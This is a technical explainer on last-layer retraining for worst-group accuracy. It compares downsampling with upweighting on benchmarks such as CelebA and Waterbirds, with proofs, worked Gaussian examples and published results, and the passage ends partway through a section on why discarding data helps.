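# Downsampling and upweighting in last-layer retraining: worst-group accuracy and variance

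## Groups, worst-group accuracy and retraining the last layer

Last-layer retraining is a low-compute repair for classifiers that do well on average but badly on some small part of their data. An engineer freezes all of a trained network except its final linear layer, then refits that layer on data in which every part counts equally. The two common ways to balance the parts are downsampling and upweighting. Downsampling discards examples from the larger parts until all parts are the same size. Upweighting keeps every example and multiplies the loss on those from the smaller parts. In *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) saw results vary more from run to run with downsampling than with upweighting on almost every dataset they tried.

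### Groups and the worst group

The standard example is CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs. The task is to predict whether the person is blond. Each photograph is also labeled male or female, so the two labels split the collection into four groups: blond women, blond men, non-blond women and non-blond men. In this literature, a group is a set of examples that share a class label and a second attribute. Groups with many examples are called majority groups, and those with few are called minority groups.

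Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) report in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that 24% of the women in CelebA's training data are blond, compared with 2% of the men. Gender therefore predicts hair colour rather well. A classifier that labelled every man "not blond" would be right about 98% of the men but wrong about every blond man. A pattern like this, which predicts the label in the training data but fails in some groups, is called a spurious correlation.

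Ordinary training does little to discourage the shortcut. It minimizes the average loss over all $n$ training examples,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i),$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the classifier's output for example $i$, $y_i$ is the correct label, and $\ell$ grows as the output gets further from the label. The technical name is empirical risk minimization (ERM). Blond men make up 1,387 of CelebA's 162,770 training photographs, less than 1%, so mistakes on them barely move the average. When Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, in this way, it classified 94.8% of test photographs correctly on average and 41.1% in its worst group.

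Worst-group accuracy (WGA) is the lowest accuracy when each group is measured separately, and worst-group error is one minus WGA. WGA is useful because average accuracy cannot drop below it if the mix of groups changes after deployment while each group stays as it was. It is also a noisy measure, since it can rest on very few examples. CelebA's test split contains 180 blond men, so a single photograph changes the accuracy in that group by more than half a percentage point.

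Sagawa and colleagues also built Waterbirds, the other dataset that nearly every paper on the subject uses. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of land or water. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and in the training data 95% of each kind are on the matching background. There are 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. ERM reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in the worst group. On both datasets, the same networks classified at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group correctly, so the failure appears only on new pictures.

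The other two datasets are usually CivilComments and MultiNLI, which are both text. In CivilComments, the classifier labels online comments as toxic or not, and the second attribute is whether a comment mentions a demographic identity such as a religion or a race. Some papers use a version with overlapping groups, one for each identity. The counts below are for the simpler version with four groups. MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs in which the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. The second attribute is whether the second sentence contains a negation word such as "never", which is correlated with contradiction. Stromberg and colleagues add CMNIST, handwritten digits whose colour matches the class 90% of the time.

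The data for refitting the last layer, the retraining set, usually come from a benchmark's validation split, which the first round of training did not touch. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, list the group sizes, from which these totals follow:

| Benchmark | Groups | Validation examples | Largest group | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
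| CelebA | 4 | 19,867 | 8,535 (non-blond women) | 182 (blond men) |
| Waterbirds | 4 | 1,199 | 467 (landbirds on land) | 133 (waterbirds, on either background) |
| CivilComments | 4 | 45,180 | 25,159 (not toxic, no identity) | 2,111 (toxic, no identity) |
| MultiNLI | 6 | 82,462 | 26,949 (entailment, no negation) | 613 (entailment, negation) |

The Waterbirds validation split is unusual because Sagawa and colleagues divided each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds. The background therefore doesn't predict the kind of bird in that split, and the only remaining imbalance is that landbirds outnumber waterbirds by about 3.5 to 1. CelebA's validation split is almost exactly as imbalanced as its training split, so there is much more imbalance to correct. This difference is one reason to read Waterbirds results with some care.

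### What the features already contain

A deep classifier consists of a feature extractor followed by a head. The extractor is the long stack of layers that turns an image or a text into a list of numbers, its features (the whole list is also known as an embedding). For ResNet-50 the list has 2,048 entries. The head is a single linear layer on top. With two classes it multiplies each feature by a weight, adds everything up and converts the sum into a probability:

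$$p(y=1\mid z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot z+b)}},$$

where $z$ is the list of features, $w$ the list of weights and $b$ a constant. So the head has 2,049 adjustable numbers, against more than 23 million in the extractor.

A network could fail on blond men for either of two reasons. Its features might carry too little information about hair colour, in which case a new head can't help and the extractor needs retraining, which takes a lot of compute. Or the features might carry enough information, but the head puts too much weight on those that track gender, in which case a new head can help.

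Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on Waterbirds by removing the backgrounds. Their ERM network had a WGA of 73.8% on the original test images and, with no further training, 93.7% on the same birds against plain grey. A network trained on grey backgrounds from the start did only slightly better, at 95.5%. They then removed every minority example from the training data, so that the background predicted the label perfectly. WGA fell to 38.4% on the original images but was still 94% on grey. Removing the backgrounds leaves two groups instead of four, one for each kind of bird, which makes a high WGA slightly easier to reach, but this can hardly explain gaps of 20 and 56 points. The networks had learned to recognize the birds, but the backgrounds in the original images were overriding what they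 had learned.

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the loss of the worst-performing group and needs a group label for every training example. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko et al., 2022) reports a WGA on Waterbirds of 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for group DRO. After the last layer of each model was retrained on group-balanced data, ERM reached 91.1% and group DRO 90%. Across all the paper's datasets, no specialized method beat ERM by more than one or two points after this retraining, which indicates that most of the specialized methods' advantage had come from the last layer.

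Waterbirds is a favourable test of this argument because its networks are pretrained on ImageNet, a large general collection of labelled photographs, and already have useful features for recognising birds. Izmailov and colleagues got 88.2% worst-group accuracy by fitting a last layer to the features of a ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds. On CelebA, the same method gave Kirichenko and colleagues 73.1%, compared with 88.3% when the feature extractor had also trained on CelebA. So on CelebA the features do come from ordinary training on the skewed data, and they are still good enough for retraining the last layer to give a large improvement.

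The extractor's features do not always separate useful signals from spurious ones. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined individual features in a skin-cancer classifier whose training images of benign lesions often showed a coloured patch on the skin. Some of the features that the new head kept responded to the lesion when no patch was present and to the patch when there was one. A linear head can change the weight of such a feature but cannot separate the two responses. There is also no good theory of why ERM learns the useful features alongside the spurious ones, which Hill and colleagues list as an open question, so the case for leaving the extractor unchanged is empirical.

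### Refitting the head

The frozen extractor runs once over the retraining set, and its features are saved. Logistic regression then fits a new head to these features to replace the old one, choosing $w$ and $b$ to minimize the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the head gives to the correct label. For CelebA, the saved features form a table with at most 19,867 rows and 2,048 columns. The loss is convex, meaning that any local minimum is also a global minimum, so the solver's starting point does not matter. Once they had the features, Kirichenko and colleagues refitted a head on 1.2 million images in minutes on one graphics processor. Trying another setting, or another random subset of the data, therefore takes very little compute.

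Kirichenko and colleagues got higher worst-group accuracy when they fitted the head to held-out validation data than when they fitted it to the original training data (88.3% against 80.7% on CelebA, and 92.9% against 90.2% on Waterbirds). This is probably because the network has already fitted its training examples almost perfectly, including those from minority groups, so their features separate the classes more cleanly than those of new examples and the head learns less from them about the errors it will have to avoid.

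Most of these refits include a penalty. L1 regularization adds to the loss the sum of the absolute values of the head's weights, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$ that the user chooses. It pushes many weights to exactly zero, so the head ignores the corresponding features. Kirichenko and colleagues chose it because their balanced retraining sets were small compared with the number of features. In the reproduction by Le and colleagues, about 65% of the head's weights on Waterbirds were zero.

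Hill and colleagues varied the group proportions in the first training set and the retraining set separately, and found that retraining the last layer tended to beat ERM only when the retraining set was the better balanced of the two. When both sets are equally skewed, the new last layer makes largely the same errors as the old one, so the method of balancing deserves attention.

### The two procedures

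Suppose the retraining set has $n$ examples in $G$ groups. Group $g$ has $n_g$ examples, a share of $\pi_g = n_g/n$, and the smallest group has $n_{\min}$.

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) formally defines **downsampling** as sorting the examples by group, then drawing $n_{\min}$ examples from each group uniformly at random, without replacement. Last-layer retraining then fits the head to these $G \times n_{\min}$ examples with the ordinary, unweighted loss. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko and colleagues introduced, balances its data this way and averages the heads from several draws.

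**Upweighting.** Keep all $n$ examples and multiply the loss of every example in group $g$ by $1/(G\pi_g)$. With the L1 penalty, the head minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{G\,\pi_{g(i)}}\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1,$$

where $g(i)$ is the group of example $i$. A group with exactly its fair share, $1/G$ of the data, gets a weight of 1. Smaller groups get more and larger groups less. The average weight over the whole dataset is also 1, so a given $\lambda$ is about as strong, relative to the loss, as it would be without weights. Some papers scale differently. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, leave the majority at 1 and multiply the minority's loss by the ratio of the two sizes. With two categories that differs from the formula above only by a constant factor, which changes nothing except the effective strength of the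 penalty.

On CelebA's full validation split, $G=4$ and $n_{\min}=182$, and the two procedures come out as follows:

| Group | Examples | Share | Kept by downsampling | Discarded | Weight in upweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 8,535 | 43.0% | 182 | 8,353 | 0.58 |
| Non-blond men | 8,276 | 41.7% | 182 | 8,094 | 0.60 |
| Blond women | 2,874 | 14.5% | 182 | 2,692 | 1.73 |
| Blond men | 182 | 0.9% | 182 | 0 | 27.29 |
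| All | 19,867 | 100% | 728 | 19,139 | |

Downsampling keeps 728 photographs and discards 19,139, or 96% of the data. It keeps every photograph of a blond man, but each photograph of a non-blond woman has about a 1 in 47 chance of being kept. Retraining then fits the last layer's 2,049 parameters to those 728 examples. Upweighting keeps all the data but counts the loss on each photograph of a blond man 47 times as much as the loss on each photograph of a non-blond woman, so that the weights in each group add up to the same total, about 4,967.

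In practice the retraining set is often even smaller. Stromberg and colleagues refit on half of the validation split and use the other half to choose $\lambda$. An even split would leave 91 blond men, and downsampling would keep 364 photographs in all. The weights would stay the same, because they depend only on each group's share. Kirichenko and colleagues also choose $\lambda$ on one half, but then refit on the full split. Both approaches need group labels for the retraining set, but not for the much larger training set.

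Upsampling, a third procedure, is easy to confuse with upweighting, but it changes how often each example is drawn during training instead of changing the loss. The algorithm first picks a group uniformly at random, then picks an example from that group. On the CelebA data, a particular blond man would be drawn once in 728 draws on average, and a particular non-blond woman once in 34,140. In expectation this gives the same loss as upweighting, but the draws add randomness. Upweighting avoids this by putting the factor directly into the loss formula, which a logistic regression solver can use without modification.

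Names for these methods vary between papers. LaBonte and colleagues call downsampling "subsetting", while Idrissi and colleagues call it "subsampling" and use "reweighting" to mean upsampling. Many papers balance classes instead of groups, which requires no group labels but achieves less because the groups can stay imbalanced. For example, downsampling CelebA's validation split by class would keep 3,056 blond and 3,056 non-blond people, but only 182 of the blond people would be men.

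## Why both methods aim at the same classifier

On CelebA, downsampling fits the head to 728 photographs and upweighting fits it to 19,867. *Theoretical Guarantees of Data Augmented Last Layer Retraining Methods* (Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar, 2024) proves that the two methods would still arrive at the same head with unlimited data. Any difference between them in practice must therefore come from the limited amount of data or from the details of the fitting.

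### The proof

With unlimited data, the average loss over the retraining set becomes the expected loss, which is the average over the whole population that the examples come from. Write $\mathbb{E}$ for this average and $\mathbb{E}_g$ for the average over group $g$ alone. Upweighting multiplies the loss on each example by $1/(G\pi_g)$, so it looks for the classifier $f$ that minimizes

$$L_{\text{up}}(f)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G\,\pi_g}\,\ell(f(x),y)\right].$$

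An average over the population equals the sum of the group averages, each multiplied by the group's share:

$$L_{\text{up}}(f)=\sum_{g=1}^{G}\pi_g\,\mathbb{E}_g\left[\frac{1}{G\,\pi_g}\,\ell(f(x),y)\right].$$

Every example in a group has the same weight, so the weight can move outside the group's average:

$$L_{\text{up}}(f)=\sum_{g=1}^{G}\frac{\pi_g}{G\,\pi_g}\,\mathbb{E}_g\left[\ell(f(x),y)\right].$$

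The two $\pi_g$ cancel, which leaves

$$L_{\text{up}}(f)=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\mathbb{E}_g\left[\ell(f(x),y)\right].$$

Downsampling discards examples at random within each group, so it changes the group sizes but not the distribution within each group. Each group's share becomes $1/G$ and every weight is 1, so the expected loss is again $\frac{1}{G}\sum_g \mathbb{E}_g[\ell(f(x),y)]$. The two objectives are equal for every $f$, so a classifier that minimizes one also minimizes the other.

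On CelebA, for example, each group's share times its weight comes to 0.25.

The proof assumes only that every group has a nonzero share of the population and that downsampling discards examples at random within each group. It holds for any data distribution, any loss and any number of groups, and $f$ need not be linear. The two objectives stay equal when a penalty on the head's weights is added, because the penalty depends only on $w$ and adds the same amount to both. Welfert and colleagues draw this conclusion for the L1 penalty in DFR, using squared error as the loss.

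The equality alone doesn't guarantee that the shared head does well on every group. Both methods minimize the average of the group losses, whereas group DRO minimizes the largest. A head could have a low average loss and still do badly on one group. Calculating the worst-group error requires an assumption about how the features are distributed.

### Four groups of Gaussian features

Welfert and colleagues use a model with two classes and two values of the second attribute. Waterbirds is a convenient picture of it, with the kind of bird as the class and the background as the attribute. They make four assumptions:

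1. The features in each group have a Gaussian distribution. Each group has its own mean, but all four have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, so the four clouds of points have the same size and shape.
2. The two classes are equally common. Each of the two minority groups has a share $\pi_0$, which is at most 1/4, and each majority group has a share $1/2-\pi_0$.
3. The difference between the class means, $\Delta_D$, is the same for both values of the attribute. In the Waterbirds picture, it leads from the average landbird to the average waterbird on the same background. It follows that the attribute difference, $\Delta_C$, is the same for both classes. Here it leads from a water background to a land background behind the same kind of bird. The four means are then the corners of a parallelogram.
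4. $\Delta_D$ and $\Delta_C$ are orthogonal, in the sense that $\Delta_C^{T}\Sigma^{-1}\Delta_D=0$.

The $\Sigma^{-1}$ in the last condition corrects for the spread of the features and the correlations between them. Lengths in this model use the same correction, $\lVert v\rVert=\sqrt{v^{T}\Sigma^{-1}v}$, so $\lVert\Delta_D\rVert=3$ means that the class means are three standard deviations apart. Two vectors can satisfy the condition without being perpendicular in the usual sense. In Welfert and colleagues' simulation, the ordinary angle between them is 135 degrees.

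Orthogonality matters because the head has only one threshold. When orthogonality holds, the background doesn't affect the score along the direction that best separates the two kinds of bird, so one threshold works for both backgrounds. Otherwise, changing the background would shift every score, and a threshold that suited birds on water would be too high or too low for birds on land.

The head is a linear function $w\cdot x+b$, where $x$ now stands for the features. It is fitted by squared error to labels of 0 and 1, and it predicts class 1 whenever its output exceeds 1/2. ERM picks up the background because the background is part of the difference between the average waterbird and the average landbird:

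$$\bar\Delta=\Delta_D-(1-4\pi_0)\,\Delta_C.$$

If 2% of the data are in each minority group, the second term contains 92% of the full background difference. Solving for the best weights gives a head that points along $\Sigma^{-1}(\Delta_D-c\,\Delta_C)$, with

$$c=\frac{1-4\pi_0}{1+2\pi_0(1-2\pi_0)\lVert\Delta_C\rVert^2}.$$

The number $c$ measures how much the head relies on the background. It is close to 1 when the minority groups have almost disappeared and 0 when all four groups are the same size. The paper's appendix then gives the worst-group error of ERM, which occurs in the minority groups:

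$$\text{WGE}_{\text{ERM}}=\Phi\left(\frac{-\lVert\Delta_D\rVert^2+c\,\lVert\Delta_C\rVert^2}{2\sqrt{\lVert\Delta_D\rVert^2+c^2\lVert\Delta_C\rVert^2}}\right).$$

$\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. The majority groups have the same formula with a minus sign in front of $c\,\lVert\Delta_C\rVert^2$, because there the background helps. Both balanced methods have $\pi_0=1/4$ in effect, so $c=0$ and the formula shrinks to

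$$\text{WGE}_{\text{balanced}}=\Phi\left(-\frac{\lVert\Delta_D\rVert}{2}\right).$$

The attribute no longer appears. No classifier of any kind could have a lower worst-group error in this model, because even on a single background, with both kinds of bird equally common, the overlap between the two clouds makes this error rate unavoidable.

### A worked example

Take $\lVert\Delta_D\rVert=\lVert\Delta_C\rVert=3$ and $\pi_0=0.02$. The background is then exactly as easy to detect as the kind of bird, and 4% of the birds are on the wrong background. The reliance on the background is

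$$c=\frac{1-0.08}{1+0.04\times0.96\times9}=\frac{0.92}{1.3456}\approx0.684,$$

and the worst-group error of ERM is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{-9+0.684\times9}{2\sqrt{9+0.684^2\times9}}\right)\approx\Phi(-0.392)\approx34.8\%.$$

The balanced methods have an error of $\Phi(-1.5)\approx6.7\%$ in every group.

ERM misclassifies only 1.9% of examples in the majority groups, and its average error on the original mix of groups is about 3.2%. Balancing cuts the worst-group error by a factor of five but roughly doubles the average error, to 6.7%. This increase is exactly the same for both balanced methods, so it gives no reason to choose one over the other.

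ERM can also do worse than guessing in the minority groups. If the classes are slightly closer together, with $\lVert\Delta_D\rVert=2.4$ and everything else unchanged, its worst-group error rises to 52.5%, compared with 11.5% for the balanced methods. The ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained on CelebA had a similar problem.

Real benchmarks fit the model only loosely. Blond people make up about 15% of CelebA's validation split, which breaks the assumption of equal classes. CMNIST comes much closer, with two classes of nearly equal size and about 5% of the digits in each minority group. The percentages above therefore illustrate how balancing works and aren't predictions for a particular dataset. The two methods aim at the same classifier whether or not the four assumptions hold.

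### When the group labels are wrong

Both methods rely on group labels, which can contain mistakes. Stromberg and colleagues study the case where each attribute label is flipped with probability $p$ while the class labels stay correct. They keep the four-group model but allow any symmetric distribution that meets some mild conditions, such as the Gaussian. They prove that both methods lose the same amount of worst-group accuracy as $p$ grows, until at 50% they are no better than ERM.

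The first proof does not assume that the group labels are correct, so the two methods stay equal when the labels are wrong. Wrong labels divide the population into four different groups, and both methods balance those groups equivalently. The loss of accuracy comes from what the mislabelled groups contain.

Suppose there are 10,000 examples and $\pi_0=0.02$, so that each minority group has 200 members and each majority group has 4,800. Now flip 5% of the attribute labels. Ten members of each minority group move to the majority group of the same class, and 240 majority examples move the other way. The apparent minority group has 430 members, of which only 190 really belong there. The general formula for this perceived share is

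$$\pi_0^{(p)}=(1-p)\,\pi_0+p\left(\tfrac12-\pi_0\right),$$

which comes to 4.3% here.

Downsampling keeps all 430 examples in each apparent minority group and draws 430 from each apparent majority group, including about one of the ten stray minority examples there. Each true minority group then has 191 of the 1,720 examples, or 11.1% instead of the intended 25%. Upweighting gives each apparent minority group a weight of 5.8, based on its 4.3% share, although the correct weight for a 2% group is 12.5. More than half of the examples weighted by 5.8 are from the majority. Each true minority group again has 11.1% of the total weight.

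In the model, learning from data with a true minority share of 11.1% is the same as running ERM on clean data with $\pi_0=0.111$. Putting that share into the ERM formula gives the worst-group error for either method. With $\lVert\Delta_D\rVert=\lVert\Delta_C\rVert=3$ as before, the results are:

| Attribute labels flipped | Perceived share of each minority group | True share after balancing | Worst-group error, either method |
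|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| 5% | 4.3% | 11.1% | 12.6% |
| 10% | 6.6% | 6.9% | 17.8% |
| 20% | 11.2% | 3.8% | 26.0% |
| 50% | 25.0% | 2.0% | 34.8% |

Most of the increase in error occurs at low flip rates. Flipping the first 5% of attribute labels nearly doubles the error, because 5% of a very large group contains more examples than an entire very small group. At 50%, the attribute labels are pure noise and all four apparent groups are the same size. Neither method then has any imbalance to correct, so both leave the data unchanged.

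The benchmark results are much as the theorem predicts. When Stromberg and colleagues flipped 20% of the gender labels in CelebA's retraining set, mean WGA fell from 86.1% to 78.8% with downsampling and to 78.7% with upweighting. The two means were never more than 1.5 points apart at the noise levels they tried. On MultiNLI, a 5% flip rate lowered WGA by about five points for each method. Waterbirds hardly changed, as expected, because its retraining set already splits each kind of bird evenly between the backgrounds.

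The fall in WGA all the way to ERM's level depends on the classes being equally common. They aren't on CelebA, and both methods would still balance blond against non-blond people even with random gender labels. Stromberg and colleagues measured a WGA of about 74% for balancing by class alone and 44% for retraining with no balancing, so WGA on CelebA should stay nearer to 74% even if the gender labels are useless.

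### Where the equality stops

The theorem compares the heads that minimize two objectives, but training may not reach the minimum. In *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, An, Ying and Zhu (2020) call resampling and reweighting "statistically equivalent" but show that they behave differently when training takes small steps based on random batches of data. This difference matters most when training whole networks. Hill and colleagues attribute the poor results of some balancing methods in that setting to optimization dynamics, and argue that retraining a linear layer on fixed features avoids the instability.

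Limited data are a bigger problem for last-layer retraining. For any fixed head, the downsampled loss averaged over every subset that could be drawn from a given retraining set equals the upweighted loss. But in practice the head is fitted to a single subset, and the best head for that subset is generally not the best head for the average. We therefore can't use the theorem to determine how far either method lands from the head that both aim at, or how much the result varies between runs. Stromberg and colleagues likewise note that their analysis doesn't capture the higher variance they saw with downsampling.

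In the simulation by Welfert and colleagues, the two methods converged to the same worst-group error as the data grew, but downsampling did worse with very few examples. The paper also derives convergence rates, which depend on the size of the whole dataset for upweighting and the size of the smallest group for downsampling.

Whether a training set is small depends on the number of features. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) analyses a model with two unequal classes and finds that downsampling matches optimally weighted training only as the ratio of features to examples approaches zero. With ResNet-50's 2,048 features, the ratio on CelebA is about 0.1 for upweighting, which uses the full validation split, and 2.8 for downsampling, which keeps 728 photographs.

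## The case for downsampling

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), the method that made last-layer retraining popular, balances its data by downsampling. Downsampling has also tended to be more reliable than other ways of balancing data when training whole networks. One possible theoretical explanation is that upweighting stops having any effect if a model can classify its training data perfectly and trains for long enough without a regularization penalty, whereas downsampling still has an effect. Most retrained last layers don't meet those conditions, so this argument is weaker for last-layer retraining than for whole networks.

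### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues rescale each saved feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before fitting the head with an L1 penalty. They try seven penalty strengths and keep the one with the highest WGA on the tuning half of the validation split. The final head is the average of ten fits, each with a new random draw from the larger groups.

The results, averaged over five runs, were as follows:

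| Benchmark | WGA, ERM | WGA, group DRO | WGA, DFR | Average accuracy, ERM | Average accuracy, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments (overlapping groups) | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

DFR beat group DRO or came within two points of it on every benchmark except MultiNLI. It used far fewer group labels, with 19,867 on CelebA compared with 162,770 for group DRO.

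DFR also worked on networks with very low WGA. For one choice of training settings on Waterbirds, it raised WGA from 24.1% to 88.0%. On a five-class coloured-digit dataset where the colour matched the class 99.5% of the time, ERM had a WGA of 0% and DFR reached 80.4%.

These results show that refitting the head on balanced data works, but not that downsampling is the best way to balance it. Kirichenko and colleagues make that stronger claim, calling the choice of downsampling over group-balanced sampling "hugely important". As evidence, they compare downsampling with upsampling on the same validation data. The upsampled head reached 67.7% on CelebA, about 20 points below DFR, and 89.2% on Waterbirds, about 4 points below. They attribute the smaller gap on Waterbirds to its validation split, which is already fairly balanced.

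But the comparison changed several things at once. The upsampled head was trained for ten epochs (passes through the data) with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes small steps based on random batches. DFR used a standard logistic regression solver, the L1 penalty and averaging. The penalty and averaging can't account for most of the gap on CelebA, since DFR still reached 86.0% without the penalty and about 85% with a single fit. That leaves the balancing method and the optimizer, whose effects the experiment can't separate.

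### Balancing the data for a whole network

Idrissi and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison, though for whole networks. They gave each method 50 random combinations of training settings, ran every combination five times and picked the best by its WGA on validation data. They compared downsampling with upsampling, which has the same expected loss as upweighting. The table gives the mean WGA on test data, with standard deviations:

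| Benchmark | Downsampling | Upsampling |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 85.6 ± 2.3% | 84.3 ± 1.8% |
| Waterbirds | 89.1 ± 1.1% | 87.6 ± 1.6% |
| MultiNLI | 68.9 ± 0.8% | 69.6 ± 1.0% |
| CivilComments | 71.8 ± 1.4% | 72.0 ± 1.9% |

Downsampling and upsampling tie here, but Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying downsampling first, partly because it is faster. A typical epoch took 5 minutes with downsampling and 33 with upsampling. Speed matters much less when retraining only the last layer, which takes minutes at most with either method.

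Another argument for downsampling is that it needs less careful tuning. With only weak regularization (no early stopping and a very small penalty on the network's weights), average worst-group accuracy (WGA) across the four benchmarks fell by 12 points with upsampling but only 1.5 with downsampling. Upsampled networks also tended to reach their best WGA early and then get worse, while downsampled ones stayed fairly stable over long training runs.

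The same thing happened in a small artificial example with a linear classifier, which is closer to last-layer retraining. The data had one useful feature, one spurious feature and 1,200 noise features. Downsampling gave a classifier that relied on the useful feature. Upsampling did too, but only if training stopped at the right moment.

Idrissi and colleagues point out that upsampling with early stopping resembles downsampling. One epoch of group-balanced sampling on CelebA's training data draws about 40,700 images from each group. By my estimate from the group sizes, this would include each image of a blond man about 29 times but only 43% of the images of non-blond women. So a network that stops early has trained on all of the smallest group but only part of the largest.

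Model size also matters. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* reports that enlarging already large models increased worst-group error with reweighting and reduced it with downsampling. On CelebA, a large downsampled model had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for a small reweighted one, although their average errors were almost the same (11.1% and 11.3%). Large models can usually classify all their training examples correctly, and upweighting should stop working when they do.

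### Why the weights stop mattering

Data are separable if a linear head can classify every example correctly. Code the two classes as $y_i=+1$ and $y_i=-1$, and write the head's weights as $w=Ru$, where $u$ is a direction of length 1 and $R$ is the size of the weights. Write the constant as $b=R\beta$. The signed distance of example $i$ from the decision boundary is its margin,

$$m_i=y_i(u\cdot z_i+\beta),$$

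which is positive when the head classifies the example correctly. If example $i$ has weight $c_i$ in the loss, the total logistic loss is

$$\sum_i c_i\log\left(1+e^{-Rm_i}\right).$$

On separable data, some choice of $u$ and $\beta$ makes every margin positive. Increasing $R$ then lowers the loss on every example without changing any predictions. The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so no head of finite size minimizes the loss, and gradient descent keeps increasing $R$.

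Once $R$ is large, the loss on an example is very close to $c_ie^{-Rm_i}$, which we can rewrite as

$$c_i e^{-Rm_i}=e^{-R\left(m_i-\frac{\ln c_i}{R}\right)}.$$

Giving an example weight $c_i$ therefore has the same effect as moving it closer to the boundary by $(\ln c_i)/R$, which approaches zero as $R$ grows.

For instance, suppose we have one feature and two examples, one at −1 with a weight of 1 and one at +1 with a weight of 47, the ratio of non-blond women to blond men on CelebA. With equal weights, the best boundary would be at 0. With these weights, it is at about −0.39 when $R=5$, which is noticeably farther from the second example, but at about −0.04 when $R=50$.

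The examples closest to the boundary come to dominate the loss. At $R=10$, an example with a margin of 1 contributes about 22,000 times as much as one with a margin of 2. Reducing the loss further requires increasing the smallest margin, so the head approaches the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent on the unpenalized logistic loss converges to this classifier on separable data.

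The maximum-margin classifier depends only on where the examples are, so any set of positive weights leads to the same classifier. Downsampling, however, removes examples, probably including some of those nearest the boundary, and this moves the boundary.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether the same thing happens in deep networks. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. The class weights changed the predictions early in training, but after 1,000 epochs they had no clear relation to how often a network predicted "dog". On a typical test image, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed on the label, compared with 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting point.

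They also removed examples from one class and weighted the loss to compensate. The removal clearly shifted predictions towards the larger class, and the weights did not shift them back. Flipping 5% of the labels, so that the true classes overlapped, made little difference because the networks could still fit every training example. A smaller replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), found the same fading effect on separable artificial data and on photographs.

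The effect of the weights can take a long time to fade. A language network that people usually fine-tune for three or four epochs needed more than 100 before its predictions settled. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) analyses linear models and finds that on separable data the weights affect how fast training converges. The weights can therefore matter a great deal in a run of ordinary length, even if they make no difference in the limit.

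### Why discarding examples still helps

The separability argument explains why upweighting might fail, but not why downsampling should give a better boundary. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) explains this in terms of the most extreme examples in each group. A larger group usually has more extreme examples, and these push the maximum-margin boundary towards the smaller group.

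An example with one feature shows how this works. One class has 10,000 examples drawn from a Gaussian distribution centred on −4, and the other has 100 drawn from one centred on +4, both with a standard deviation of 1. The ideal boundary is at 0, by symmetry. The maximum-margin boundary is halfway between the highest example of the lower class and the lowest example of the upper class.

The highest of 10,000 Gaussian draws is on average 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the lower class reaches up to about −0.15. The lowest of 100 draws is on average only 2.51 standard deviations below the mean, so the upper class reaches down to about 1.49. The boundary is halfway between them:

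$$\frac{-0.15+1.49}{2}=0.67.$$

Randomly discarding 9,900 examples of the larger class lowers its highest remaining example to about −1.49 on average and moves the expected boundary to 0. In any single draw, the boundary is typically about 0.3 from its expected position, with or without downsampling.

The smaller class has an error rate of about 0.044% with the boundary at 0.67 and about 0.003%, roughly 14 times lower, with the boundary at 0. Upweighting the 100 examples by any factor would leave the maximum-margin boundary at 0.67, because it would not move either of the two extreme examples.

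The result depends on the tails of the distribution, meaning how often it produces values far from the centre. Suppose the two classes are uniform instead, on the intervals from −5 to −3 and from 3 to 5. Both classes now have a hard edge, and 100 draws are already enough to get very close to it. The expected positions are:

| Distribution | Examples in each class | Highest of lower class | Lowest of upper class | Boundary |
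|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 10,000 and 100 | −0.15 | 1.49 | 0.67 |
| Gaussian | 100 and 100 | −1.49 | 1.49 | 0 |
| Uniform | 10,000 and 100 | −3.00 | 3.02 | 0.01 |
| Uniform | 100 and 100 | −3.02 | 3.02 | 0 |

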